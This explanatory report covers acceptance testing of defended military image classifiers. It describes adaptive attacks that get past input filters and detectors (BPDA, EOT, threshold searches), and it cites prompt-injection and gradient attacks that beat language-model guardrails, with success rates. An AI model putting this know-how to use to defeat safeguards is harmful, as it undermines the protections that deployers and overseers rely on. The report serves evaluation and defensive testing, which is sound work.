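Britain's defence ministry published its directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, in November 2024. It puts the ministry's AI ethics principles, including reliability, into practice and requires defence organizations to name senior officers responsible for AI. The directive binds the ministry's own staff, so a vendor has to disclose its filter only if the ministry writes that duty into the contract.

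NATO members agreed on six principles for military AI in 2021, including reliability and traceability, and their revised 2024 strategy calls for an alliance-wide system of AI testing. These are political commitments between governments, so they don't oblige vendors to disclose anything.

### What testers need besides the weights

The vendor must disclose its **preprocessing code**, so that testers can see which step blocks the gradient and write a substitute for it. A written description can mislead them. Suppose the vendor of the two-pixel classifier says that its filter rounds each pixel to the nearest 0.1, but the code rounds down. Testers who trusted the description might submit (0.44, 0.56), expecting the filter to return (0.4, 0.6), which fools the model. The filter instead returns (0.4, 0.5), and the model correctly outputs "vehicle." The testers might conclude that the defense works,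 although submitting (0.4, 0.6) would have beaten it.

**Detector thresholds.** If testers know the suspicion score at which a detector rejects an image, they can stop lowering the score once it is safely below that point and use the rest of the permitted change to alter the model's label. Keeping the threshold secret may give little protection, because testers who can see the scores can sort 1,000 pictures by score, submit the middle one, and keep halving the range. Ten submissions will show which two neighboring scores the threshold lies between. Without the scores, the search is harder, and testers may waste much of the permitted change.

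**Sources of randomness.** EOT works only if testers average over the same random choices that the defense makes. Suppose the filter rotates each picture by a random angle of up to 10 degrees either way, but testers assume a limit of 5. Half of the real angles will then fall outside the range their attack covers. The vendor should disclose the distribution of every random choice, how the system generates its seeds, and how testers can hold the random numbers constant while debugging the attack.

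The vendor must disclose **the attacks used in training**, so that testers know what the model has learned to resist. If the vendor trained it on one-step attacks, testers can begin with multi-step attacks. If every training attack changed pixels by at most 4 brightness levels, testers can check whether accuracy collapses at the contract's limit of 8. The vendor already has this information in its training code, so sharing it takes almost no effort.

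**Earlier failed tests.** A list of the attacks that beat previous versions, and the changes the vendor made in response, gives testers ideas to try first. It also helps them judge whether the vendor fixed the weakness or only stopped one attack. The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems recommends learning what performance data the developer will retain, because a model's history can indicate how it will behave in untested conditions. The contract has to require these records from the start, since a vendor has little reason to document its own failures.

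The vendor must give testers **a version of the model that returns gradients**, because the software on the drone may be a compressed program that can label pictures but can't compute gradients. Without gradients, testers could nudge each number in a picture in turn and see how the score changes. A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so an attack of 100 steps would take about 15 million queries per picture, or almost 42 hours at 100 queries a second. With gradients, the same attack needs 100 gradient computations. Better black-box attacks use far fewer queries than nudging each number, but they have less information to guide them than attacks that use gradients.

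Vendors may already have such a version. The diagnostic tools in the guidebook on AI-enabled systems include saliency maps, which show how strongly each part of an input affects the output. Developers commonly compute these maps from the same derivatives that PGD uses, so a vendor that produces them this way can probably provide gradients for an attack. The guidebook says that developers often remove diagnostic tools before fielding a system, and that the government has to contract for expanded ones if it wants them.

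Testers should use the version with gradients to search for attacks and the fielded version for the final score. They should first run the same ordinary images through both. If their outputs often differ, an attack that works on one may fail on the other for reasons unrelated to the defense. *DoD Manual 5000.101* already has testers consider how compressing or converting a model affects it.

Retraining can change a model unpredictably and make earlier disclosures out of date, so the vendor should provide new weights, code and thresholds with each update that the army intends to test.

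### Data rights

In American defense contracts, data rights are the government's licenses to use, copy and share what a vendor has made. The vendor normally keeps ownership. Under DFARS, the Pentagon's supplement to the federal acquisition rules, the standard license depends mainly on who paid for development.

| Who paid | Standard license | What the government may do |
|---|---|---|
| The government | Unlimited rights | Use and share the material for any purpose |
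| Both | Government purpose rights | Use it, and share it with other contractors for government work |
| The vendor, for technical data | Limited rights | Use it inside the government, with few exceptions for outsiders |
| The vendor, for software | Restricted rights | Run it on one computer at a time, with few exceptions for outsiders |
| The vendor, for commercial software | The vendor's usual license | Whatever that license allows |

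Technical data includes specifications and software documentation, while software includes source code and algorithms. Trained weights don't fit neatly into either category. Like source code, they determine what the program does, but they are also a file of numbers that a separate program reads. The contract should name the weights to avoid a later dispute over which definition applies.

Where practicable, the government's rights in each component depend on who paid for it. Suppose the army pays the vendor to train a classifier on drone footage, and the vendor adds a filter it had developed earlier with its own money. The army might get unlimited rights in the classifier but only restricted rights in the filter, which is the part testers most need to study.

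A license also doesn't require the vendor to deliver anything. The army could have unlimited rights in source code that it never receives because nobody put the code on the list of deliverables. One standard clause lets the government order more data and software for up to three years after acceptance, but only material that the vendor generated while performing the contract. The clause wouldn't cover a filter that the vendor had finished before the contract.

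With restricted rights, the army could run the delivered filter in a test. But if the vendor delivered only a compiled program, testers would have no source code and probably no gradients. They might also need the vendor's permission to involve a university laboratory. DFARS makes an exception for certain support contractors that give the government independent advice and agree to keep the material secret, but an attack team wouldn't automatically qualify. Commercial software can be even harder to test, because its licenses often forbid reverse engineering.

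The best time to solve these problems is before the army chooses a vendor, because it has much less leverage once it has signed a contract. Bidders normally have to list the restrictions they intend to claim. If the filter is on that list, the army can still make access to it a condition of the award or buy from a competitor.

The guidebook on AI-enabled systems suggests asking for bids with different levels of data sharing. Suppose a vendor offers the drone classifier for $10 million without access to the filter's code and for $10.2 million with it. If testing would cost $500,000 without the code and $200,000 with it, the bid that includes access costs less overall, at $10.4 million against $10.5 million. The guidebook advises testers to explain the value of information partly in terms of such savings. For an adaptive attack, the stronger argument for access is that black-box testing may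 never produce the same evidence, even with more money.

### Protecting the vendor's secrets

Vendors have good reasons to limit access. The filter's design may be the main difference between competing products, and the test team may include people from a competitor. A leak would also hurt the army, because an enemy with the weights could practice white-box attacks without capturing a drone. Companies that run large models on their own servers have even more to lose, since the weights may be worth far more than any single defense contract.

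One way testers can reduce these risks is to work in an on-site enclave, where isolated computers hold the complete model, and take out only results that a security officer has checked. The contract terms in *DoD Manual 5000.101* mention access to the developer's computing environment, so an enclave at the vendor's site would fit the manual.

That arrangement could expose test images that the manual requires testers to withhold from developers, because the vendor might see any images loaded onto its machines. Testers could instead develop the attack at the vendor's site with images that both sides already have, then run the finished attack on the withheld images in a government facility. To confirm that both sites have the same software, they can compare hashes, short fingerprints that change whenever anyone alters a file. The vendor shouldn't be able to watch the attack and adjust the defense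 before the final run.

A gradient-only interface keeps the weights on the vendor's server. Testers send in a picture and get back the scores and gradients. If the interface returns only the gradient through the complete system, that gradient is useless against the rounding filter because it is zero. Testers also need to see the filter's output for each picture and request the classifier's gradient at that output, which is the information BPDA uses.

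The interface should also return a separate gradient for each label's score, because testers may need a different loss function from the one the vendor chose. A model with five labels would need five gradients per picture. To raise the bus score relative to the tank score, testers subtract the tank gradient from the bus gradient. They can combine the gradients similarly for any other smooth loss based on the scores, without asking the vendor to change the software.

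Gradients can also reveal a model's parameters. The two-pixel classifier computes 2a − b − 0.28. A single gradient, (2, −1), reveals both of its weights, and the score of 0.22 at (0.5, 0.5) then reveals the constant. Each answer reveals far less about a large network, but a vendor could reasonably log all requests and limit their number. The limit has to allow enough requests for EOT and repeated restarts, or testers won't be able to test the defense properly.

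Escrow solves a narrower problem. The vendor deposits the code and weights with a neutral company, which releases them under conditions set in the contract. If the contract allows release only when the vendor goes bankrupt, escrow doesn't help with an acceptance test. It is more useful if a scheduled test or a suspected attack in the field also triggers release, because the army can then examine the exact version it bought, even if the vendor has since replaced it.

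A third-party team with security clearance can also run the attacks under a secrecy agreement. The vendor could veto direct competitors, but it shouldn't be able to choose the team alone, because it would have a reason to prefer a weak one. The team could give the army its scores, its methods and the images that fooled the model, while leaving the vendor's source code out of the report.

The vendor of a hosted language model can withhold the weights and still disclose the guardrail's instructions, code, filter rules and thresholds. Disclosing these can make a test stronger. The search attack on MELON succeeded 95 percent of the time when the attacker knew the defense's design and 76 percent of the time without that knowledge.

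### What a black-box test can still support

Some vendors will refuse all of these arrangements. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors who can only send inputs and read outputs will miss too much. They can't study a system's components separately, may have trouble finding rare failures, and learn little about why a failure happened. The paper calls for auditors to have white-box access as well as "outside-the-box" information, such as documentation, training details and the developer's own test results. To reduce the risk of leaks, it proposes a similar mix of controlled interfaces, secure sites and legal agreements.

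The table applies this idea to the drone classifier. If capable testers attack the system and fail, their level of access determines which claim the result supports.

| Access | What testers can try | What a failed attack supports |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Label-based searches and attacks built on other models | Resistance to an enemy with the same number of queries |
| Labels and scores | Searches guided by the scores, such as Square | The same, for an enemy who can also see scores |
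| Code and design, without weights | Attacks on a close copy that the testers train themselves | Resistance to an enemy who knows the design but has no working copy |
| Gradients through an interface | PGD, BPDA and EOT, if the interface exposes every component | Much of a white-box claim |
| Complete copy | Any attack, including on altered versions of the model | A white-box claim, within the limits of the testers' skill |

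One objection to Casper and colleagues is that full access doesn't guarantee a good test. The designers of the broken defenses discussed earlier generally had their own code and weights, and many still reported scores that were far too high. Testers with full access can't blame a weak attack on missing information, but the army still has to check how they used that access.

Another objection is that the best attackers may not need the weights. In the contest against language-model guardrails, people beat every challenge without computing a gradient. This weakens the case for demanding the weights of every hosted model, but weights may still be useful. The attack that beat Meta-SecAlign-70B in all 50 test cases used gradients, and if a black-box attack failed against a stronger guardrail, testers still wouldn't know whether a similar gradient-based attack could beat it.

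A vendor might also object that a white-box test assumes an unrealistically powerful enemy. This objection is more convincing for a model on a guarded server than for one on a drone. If the army agrees, it should state in the contract how many queries the enemy can make, what answers they see, and which similar models they could train or download. A black-box test can then measure the risk the army has decided to accept.

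Black-box attacks are useful even when testers have a complete copy of the model, because a black-box attack that beats a white-box one is a sign of masked gradients. They can also justify rejecting a product. If a black-box attack pushes accuracy below the vendor's white-box claim within the same limits, it disproves the claim, regardless of what the vendor has kept secret. But a failed black-box attack doesn't give the army equally strong grounds for accepting the claim. The army can then insist on more access or rewrite the requirement to cover only the weaker attacker it was able to test.

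## How does Common Criteria make evaluators attack the product?

Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and operating systems. Its evaluation method, ISO/IEC 18045, requires evaluators at most levels to identify possible flaws from the product's design and then try to exploit them.

### Who does what

The developer first writes a security target, which states the product's security requirements and how thoroughly evaluators must check them. For the drone classifier, the developer might claim that the filter and classifier together keep 80 percent accuracy when no pixel changes by more than 8 brightness levels. The developer can also adopt a protection profile, a ready-made set of requirements for one type of product. A laboratory then evaluates the product, and a certification body, often part of the government,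 checks the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

Defense organizations already take part in this system. The US National Security Agency and Sweden's defense procurement agency, FMV, contributed to the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), the free edition of ISO/IEC 18045 from CCMB, the board that maintains the standard.

### The five levels of vulnerability analysis

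Common Criteria divides vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN), the search for exploitable flaws, into five levels. Evaluators at every level get the security target, the user guidance and the product.

| Level | Added design evidence | How evaluators look for flaws | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | None | Search public sources for known weaknesses | Basic |
| AVA_VAN.2 | Interface specification, design and security architecture | Also search the design documents | Basic |
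| AVA_VAN.3 | Part of the source code | Also investigate areas that raised concerns | Enhanced-Basic |
| AVA_VAN.4 | All of the source code | Examine all the evidence by a planned method | Moderate |
| AVA_VAN.5 | Same as AVA_VAN.4 | Same as AVA_VAN.4 | High |

Suppose the drone classifier's filter rounds pixel values, which hides the gradient. At AVA_VAN.1, evaluators would have the manual and the running software. They would check mailing lists and security forums for known weaknesses, but might never learn that the filter rounds pixel values.

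At AVA_VAN.2, evaluators would read about the rounding in the design documents and could suspect that it masks the gradient. To decide what to test, they rank such suspicions by how likely the flaw is, how much effort an attack would take and how much control it would give the attacker. But CCMB doesn't expect evaluators at the two lowest levels to know particular conference papers, and researchers publish many of the attacks on masked gradients in such papers.

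At AVA_VAN.3, evaluators also search conference papers, university theses and part of the source code. They follow up earlier concerns, such as an unusually complicated component. This is the lowest level at which they would be expected to find BPDA in the literature and have some of the code they need to apply it.

At AVA_VAN.4, evaluators can no longer examine only a sample of the evidence. They have to plan how to study all of it, and they should agree on the plan with the certification body. At AVA_VAN.5, they do the same work but assume a stronger attacker.

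For a machine-learning product, "source code" should include the trained weights. CCMB's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers the least abstract representation of the security functions, the one used to create them without further design work. Weights seem to fit this definition, but the contract should still name them.

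From AVA_VAN.2 upward, evaluators who fail to confirm a suspected flaw should find out whether their own analysis or the developer's documents were wrong. They must also record each test in enough detail for another evaluator to repeat it. Many published defenses that later broke had no such check on their designers' failed attacks.

### Scoring an attack

Evaluators don't have to consider attacks that require more effort than the chosen level covers. They measure effort by attack potential, the total of points given for five factors.

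| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | Up to 1 day: 0; 1 week: 1; 2 weeks: 2; 1 month: 4; 2 months: 7; 3 months: 10; 4 months: 13; 5 months: 15; 6 months: 17; longer: 19 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0; proficient: 3; expert: 6; experts in several fields: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0; restricted: 3; sensitive: 7; critical: 11 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited or unnecessary: 0; easy: 1; moderate: 4; difficult: 10; insufficient: attack impossible |
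| Equipment | Standard: 0; specialized: 4; bespoke: 7; several bespoke kinds: 9 |

Time includes both the search for a weakness and the attack itself. Restricted knowledge is what a vendor shares with other organizations under a nondisclosure agreement, while only a few individuals have critical knowledge. Specialized equipment takes some effort to obtain. CCMB's example is hundreds of PCs linked over the internet.

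The total determines which levels the product fails:

| Score | Attack potential required | Levels failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | All five |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.3 to 5 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.4 and 5 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | None |

Suppose an expert breaks the drone classifier in two weeks, using restricted design documents and ordinary computers. The attack gets 2 points for time, 6 for expertise, 3 for knowledge and 0 for equipment. If he works on his own copy, where nobody can detect him, access adds nothing:

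2 + 6 + 3 + 0 + 0 = 11

The attack requires Enhanced-Basic potential, so the product fails AVA_VAN.3 and every higher level. It could still pass AVA_VAN.1 or AVA_VAN.2. If evaluators at those levels found the weakness, they would report it as a residual vulnerability, one that takes more effort to exploit than the product has to withstand.

Changing one or more assumptions can change the result:

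| Attack on the drone classifier | Score | Levels failed |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 11 | AVA_VAN.3 to 5 |
| The attacker needs access to the product for several weeks | 15 | AVA_VAN.4 and 5 |
| The attack needs specialized computing equipment | 15 | AVA_VAN.4 and 5 |
| Only a few people at the vendor know the filter's design | 19 | AVA_VAN.4 and 5 |
| A proficient person runs published attack code within a day | 3 | All five |

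This product would pass at AVA_VAN.3 if the evaluator counted rented graphics processors as specialized equipment, and fail if the evaluator counted them as standard. CCMB acknowledges that nobody has proved the point values mathematically and that they may need adjusting for particular technologies.

The points for knowledge also reward secrecy, which conflicts with Kerckhoffs's principle. The vendor gains 8 points by letting only a few employees see the filter's design, which doesn't make the model more robust. An army that expects to lose drones to the enemy shouldn't award those points.

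The last row shows how a certificate can go out of date. If someone publishes working attack code, almost anyone can then break the product, even though it hasn't changed.

### How smart-card evaluators keep up

The general table has to cover every kind of product, so the smart-card community has its own version. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024) draws on evaluation experience and on advice from ISCI, an industry group, and JHAS, a subgroup on hardware attacks. It even rates how hard it is to remove a chip's packaging.

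According to slides from CARDIS (2012), a smart-card research conference, some of the community's most important work is deciding which attacks evaluators should try and how to interpret the results. The slides also describe separate ratings for finding an attack and for repeating it. That distinction would suit adversarial patches, because an expert might need two weeks to design a pattern that hides a tank, but a soldier could paint it on another tank in an afternoon.

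The guidance changes as attacks improve. The 2012 slides refer to version 2.7, and the Joint Interpretation Library's edition had reached version 3.2.1 by February 2024. The European Union's edition, ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), began in October 2022, was revised twice in 2023 and reached version 2 in February 2025.

Checking laboratories' skill is mostly up to the national or regional certification schemes. CCMB says every scheme has some way of doing this. For example, a certification body might have evaluators present their findings, or it might repeat their work. The smart-card community adds its own requirements for laboratories. In the EU, ENISA says, a laboratory needs accreditation and, in some cases, a separate authorization.

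These checks are better than a laboratory's own description of its skills, but a laboratory that is good at attacking chips may know little about gradients. A buyer could test this by giving the laboratory a defended model with a known weakness and seeing whether the laboratory finds it.

The smart-card approach is spreading to other products. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body, has a working group of attack experts that uses the JHAS method to rate attacks on software. GlobalPlatform's method also has to cover flaws that evaluators can't show to be exploitable, and products with more code than evaluators have time to read. Both problems would come up with machine-learning products too.

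### Does the analogy hold for machine learning?

Common Criteria already does much of what an army would want from an adaptive test. From AVA_VAN.2 upward, evaluators must base their attacks on the product's design. The scoring system also sets a limit at which they can stop, which adaptive attacks on defended models usually lack. One successful attack within that limit fails the product, however many others it withstood.

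That last rule is hard to apply to a classifier. A smart card that reveals its secret key has clearly failed, but no classifier could pass if one mislabeled tank counted as a successful attack.

Stating a rate in the security target can solve most of this problem. Suppose the vendor claims 80 percent robust accuracy. After two weeks, the expert's attack reduces accuracy to 85 percent, so the claim holds. After two months, a better attack reduces it to 70 percent, which disproves the claim. The attack now gets 7 points for time instead of 2, for a total of 16. If nobody finds an attack with a lower total that also disproves the claim, the product passes AVA_VAN.3 and fails AVA_VAN.4. The army would then know roughly how much effort it takes to disprove the vendor's figure, which it couldn't learn from a single accuracy score.

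CCMB also has a way to score attacks that depend on luck. In its example, users choose codes of at least four digits with no repeated digits and no simple sequences, which leaves 5,026 four-digit codes. A lockout limits the attacker to about one guess a minute, so guessing the code takes 2,513 minutes on average, or about 42 hours. The evaluator scores that average effort instead of the tiny chance that a single guess succeeds.

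This method could work for an enemy who has to try a patch against a live drone and succeeds in one pass out of ten, but it works less well for one who can practice on a copy of the model.

Frequent updates are a more serious problem. A certificate covers one version of a product. An evaluation costs $100,000 to more than $1 million and often takes 12 to 24 months, according to Trust Atlas' *Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408)*, an unsigned page on a reference site. If the army retrained its drone classifier every month, the certified version would be out of use long before the certificate arrived.

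Certification schemes reduce the cost of updates by separating major changes from minor ones. The European Commission set out to define both in a December 2025 amendment, which notes that minor changes often have only a limited effect on the assurance a certificate gives. The effect of a change is hard to judge for a neural network. Retraining leaves the code untouched but can change every weight, and nobody can tell how it affected robustness without attacking the model again. Small code changes can also affect robustness, as they did in the revisions of Sabre.

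Evaluators would also lack the shared experience that smart-card laboratories have. Common Criteria evaluators seem to have no agreed catalogue of attacks on defended models, and no laboratories seem to be licensed specifically for such attacks. The general method is only partly useful here. It suggests looking for malformed inputs and buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data than fits in the space it has reserved. An adversarial example is a valid image, so an evaluator who followed only these suggestions could miss it.

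### The American scheme

The US scheme, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), puts more weight on consistency. According to Trust Atlas, NIAP recognizes only evaluations against approved protection profiles, and other evaluations don't count for US national security systems. NIAP's profiles have traditionally specified the tests in advance and required only a low level of vulnerability analysis. The required level may have changed, so a program manager should check the current profile for the product type.

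The usual argument for this approach is that two laboratories running the same tests should reach the same verdict, whereas the result of an open-ended search depends on who does it. CCMB partly agrees. It says that when evaluators notice flaws through experience, others can't reproduce their approach, although the evaluators' records should let others repeat the conclusions.

For a defended model, a list of tests written in advance amounts to a fixed attack. NIAP's approach suits products whose weaknesses are well understood, and the weaknesses of defended models aren't yet well understood.

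Buyers should also ask what a certificate covers. Trust Atlas notes that buyers of AI in regulated sectors usually ask whether the underlying computer or operating system is certified, not whether the AI application is. A vendor could truthfully advertise a certificate for a drone's operating system even if nobody had attacked its classifier.

### The European scheme and AI

EUCC is the EU's version of Common Criteria. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, says certification bodies have been able to issue EUCC certificates since February 2025. The scheme has two assurance levels, "substantial" and "high." The inspection company QIMA says in *Common Criteria in 2026* that "substantial" corresponds to AVA_VAN.1 or AVA_VAN.2.

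The drone classifier could therefore still get a "substantial" certificate despite the attack that scored 11 points. An army that wanted protection against an expert who could spend two weeks on an attack would have to ask for a "high" certificate.

Private companies can certify products under EUCC. One of them, atsec, says it is authorized to certify products up to AVA_VAN.4. It has also approved two laboratories that belong to the atsec group, so the same group could test and certify a product. Accreditation rules are meant to keep the two roles separate, but a military buyer might still prefer a laboratory from outside the group.

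Work on applying Common Criteria to AI is at an early stage. ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026), a talk scheduled for October 1, 2026 at the International Common Criteria Conference, describes a modular protection profile for machine-learning systems. In contrast to evaluations that focus on exploiting the model, it proposes vulnerability analysis and traditional penetration testing aimed at AI-specific assets. This could protect a drone's model weights from theft or tampering. But unless the profile also required attacks on the model, a classifier could be certified without being tested against an adaptive attack.

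The presenters take their definitions of those assets from CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, a draft European standard on cybersecurity for AI systems. The draft entered its enquiry stage in May 2026, and publication is planned for January 2027.

Two ISO/IEC documents may be more useful for adaptive attacks. In a letter to the responsible ISO committee, the Common Criteria Users Forum (CCUF, 2026) refers to ISO/IEC 26160, on evaluating AI functionality, and ISO/IEC 25959, on applying attack potential to deep learning. ISO/IEC 25959 would be the natural place to settle how many points to assign to rented graphics processors, and whether a vendor should get any for keeping its filter secret.

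## What should a test protocol that requires adaptive attacks say?

Common Criteria evaluators have no agreed catalogue of attacks on defended models, so an army that wants an adaptive test has to write its own protocol. It can start from the checklist that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019 for researchers who test their own defenses. Its most important items are to state a precise threat model, attack the complete defense with a suitable loss function, publish the code and weights, report accuracy without attack, run basic checks on the scores, and describe every attack in full.

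Carlini and colleagues included each item because they knew of several flawed evaluations it would have exposed. They warned readers not to follow the list mechanically, since a worthless defense could satisfy every item, and the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest defenses of the time, did not satisfy them all.

Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of new defenses whose designers had tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, yet they broke all thirteen defenses they studied. A protocol that requires adaptive attacks therefore also has to specify who attacks, how much effort they spend and what records they keep.

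The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published a process closer to an acceptance test, *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve and against whom, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether all this is sufficient. Outsiders gather some of the evidence or review it. AISI wrote it for companies that want to prevent misuse of their language models. In an acceptance test, the buyer has to make the final decision instead of the developer.

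### Before the attack

The protocol should first state the exact claim being tested, because testers can't choose an attack or count its successes without one. For the drone classifier, the claim might be that it labels at least 60 percent of the test images correctly when an attacker who has a complete copy of it changes each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels. The claim should also state how to count rejected images and how many attempts the attacker gets, because repeated attempts can raise the success rate. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), repeating five kinds of prompt injection 25 times each raised their average success rate from 57 to 80 percent.

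The vendor then delivers the complete defended model, with whatever access the contract provides. Carlini and colleagues want a single command that runs the whole defense on one image, even if it is slower than the developers' own code. This saves testers much of the work of rebuilding the defense. In the 2018 study of nine defenses, the researchers spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses as attacking them. At that ratio, testers with six weeks would get one week of attacks. The test period should therefore start only when the command reproduces the accuracy the vendor reported on unattacked images.

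Testers should run fixed attacks next. A product can fail this stage within days, but surviving it isn't enough to pass the test. The attacks should differ from each other, since two nearly identical versions of PGD reveal little more than one, and at least one should be an attack that the vendor didn't use in training. Testers should also measure accuracy at several limits on the pixel change. A classifier that scores 60 percent at a limit of 8 brightness levels and 10 percent at 9 meets the claim, but it leaves no margin if the army has slightly underestimated the enemy.

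Testers then run the checks for gradient masking. If the checks show that an attack missed adversarial examples, testers have to fix the attack before drawing any conclusion from its score.

### Building the attack

For each component of the defense, testers should log how it might fail and which experiment would show this, so that a missing entry means nobody has tried to beat that component.

One of the thirteen defenses in the study by Tramèr and colleagues shows how a written hypothesis can lead to a simpler attack. The defense is a detector that runs two checks on every image. The first adds random noise and rejects the image if the classifier's output changes too much. The second counts the attack steps needed to change the label and rejects the image if there are too many. The detector's designers had attacked it with a four-term loss function, which Tramèr and colleagues thought too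 complicated to optimize.

Tramèr and colleagues instead identified the assumption behind the two checks, that no altered image is both stable under noise and close to getting a different label. To test it, they made an altered image that the classifier mislabeled with high confidence, then blended it with the original. Trying 1,000 blends sometimes failed because the blend that worked contained less than 0.01 percent of the altered image. A search that repeatedly halved the range found it. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to zero and the detector rejected none of the altered images.

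The protocol should also set a budget for people, time and computing. Nasr and colleagues object to limiting the attacker's computing, because they want to know whether a defense works, not how hard it is to break. They don't regard a defense as computationally secure if a cluster of graphics processors could beat it in a day. An acceptance test still needs a limit because it has to end, but a real enemy won't be bound by it. The army should be generous with computing, which is cheaper than skilled people. Carlini and colleagues point out that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 PGD steps but not 1,000. Testers should also record the hours they spend, so that the army can estimate the attack potential an enemy would need.

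If testers plan to reuse an attack, they should develop it on some images and score it on others, to check that it works on images it wasn't tuned to. CAISI did this with simulated office tasks when it tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time. CAISI and AISI developed a new attack for that model on a random subset of the tasks, and it succeeded 81 percent of the time on the held-out tasks.

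Finally, as with patches and guardrails, testers have to prove that the attack works on the undefended model. Carlini and colleagues suggest removing only the parts that provide security and leaving everything else the vendor added. If the model still looks robust, one of the remaining parts is probably interfering with the attack.

Faulty attack code can also make a model look robust. The two-check detector's designers left the sign function out of their PGD code. Their attack succeeded 8.5 percent of the time with one loss function and more than 32 percent with another, although the two success rates usually differ by only a few points. That gap led Tramèr and colleagues to inspect the code.

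### When to stop

Testers can stop as soon as they disprove the claim. Otherwise, they need a rule that they agreed on before the test.

Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of attack steps. If the success rate doesn't rise, more steps probably won't help, but a different attack might. PGD started from the original image fails against the rounding filter whether it runs for 100 steps or 100,000. The stopping rule should therefore also require that testers have tried every hypothesis in the log and that accuracy has fallen by no more than, say, one percentage point during the last quarter of the budget.

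AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces software that ends an evaluation once its estimates are precise or stable enough, and uses more computing where they are uncertain. Once an attack is final, this could save testers from running it on more images than they need, but it can't show whether a better attack exists.

If accuracy is still falling when the budget runs out, the army shouldn't treat the result as a clear pass. The contract should allow one extension of a fixed length and count the score at the end of it. Without this rule, the army and the vendor could argue over whether the model met the requirement.

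### The second team and the retest

A second team may think of attacks that the first one missed. Using two teams also makes it harder for someone with an interest in the result to influence the test. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of people who test generative AI, describes testing that often began only after developers had finished the software. One tester recalled that on the fifth day "my boss had already subtly hinted" that the defenders should win. In another account, managers ordered the testers to stop attacking.

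A military program manager may face similar pressure when a failed test would delay delivery, so the second team should report to someone else. It should start without seeing the first team's results, so that it doesn't copy that team's assumptions. It should then read the log and try to improve on the best attack.

The army should retest whenever the vendor changes the weights, code, thresholds or compression. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends turning successful attacks into repeatable tests. For an image classifier, testers should keep both the adversarial images and the software that made them. The software computed those images for the old weights, so a retrained model might label them correctly and still be just as easy to fool with new ones.

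These stored tests are fixed attacks, so a changed model also needs a new adaptive attack. A short one may be enough after routine retraining. If the vendor changes the defense itself, as Sabre's designers did, the army should repeat the whole protocol.

### Scoring several attacks together

Suppose the drone classifier labels 100 test images correctly with no attack. Attack A causes it to mislabel 20 of them, and attack B causes it to mislabel 25. The two sets have 10 images in common.

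| Images | Number |
|---|---|
| Broken only by A | 10 |
| Broken only by B | 15 |
| Broken by both | 10 |
| Broken by neither | 65 |

Robust accuracy is 65 percent. A tester who reported only the result of the stronger attack would say 75 percent. Carlini and colleagues' formula makes the difference clear:

robust accuracy = average over images x of [ minimum over attacks a of f(a(x)) ]

Here a(x) is the image after attack a, and f is 1 if the model labels it correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Because the minimum is inside the brackets, an image scores 0 if any attack breaks it. Taking the average for each attack first and then the minimum gives 75 percent, but that figure would apply only if the enemy had to use the same attack on every image.

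Testers should also look at the 15 images that only B broke. If these have something in common, it may show how to improve A. A small overlap between two good attacks suggests that a third might break still more images.

The contract should also fix the number of images and specify whether the measured score alone decides the result. With 100 images, a score of 65 percent has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points at 95 percent confidence, so the army can't be sure that accuracy under these attacks is above 60 percent. With 1,000 images, the margin is about 3 points.

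### What a failed attack shows

Suppose an attack fails in all of n independent trials. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit on p, with 95 percent confidence, is the value that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If an attack fails in all 300 trials, the upper limit on its success rate is about 1 percent. This holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the conditions the army cares about. Three hundred frames from one drone pass may provide little more evidence than a single trial.

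The limit applies only to the attack that the testers ran, with the settings they used. Suppose they run PGD on 3,000 images protected by the rounding filter, always starting from the original image, and it fails every time. The upper limit on that attack's success rate is 0.1 percent, but BPDA might still fool the model on most of the images. Running PGD on another million images wouldn't rule that out. Testers also can't calculate a limit for untried attacks from the ones they tried, because they didn't draw those at random from all possible attacks.

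### Sample contract wording

No standard clause for adaptive attacks seems to exist. The following draft is for the drone classifier, and its figures are only examples. A contracting officer and a lawyer would have to fit it to the rest of the contract.

1. **Claim.** The defended model shall correctly label at least 60 percent of 1,000 images selected by the government when an attacker with a complete copy of the model and its defense changes each pixel by at most 8 of 256 brightness levels. An image counts as correct only if the model labels it correctly without attack and under every attack in the test. A rejected image counts as incorrect.
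2. **Delivery.** The contractor shall deliver the source code, trained weights, thresholds and random-number settings of the complete defended model, a version that returns gradients, and one command that labels an image. The test period begins when this command reproduces the contractor's reported accuracy without attack.
3. **Attacks.** The government may use any attack within the limits in clause 1, including attacks designed for this defended model. Success against a particular attack or set of attacks does not by itself satisfy clause 1.
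4. **Effort.** The government may spend up to 16 person-weeks, divided between two teams, and 2,000 hours of graphics-processor time. If measured accuracy falls by more than one percentage point during the last quarter of this effort, the government may extend the test once, by half.
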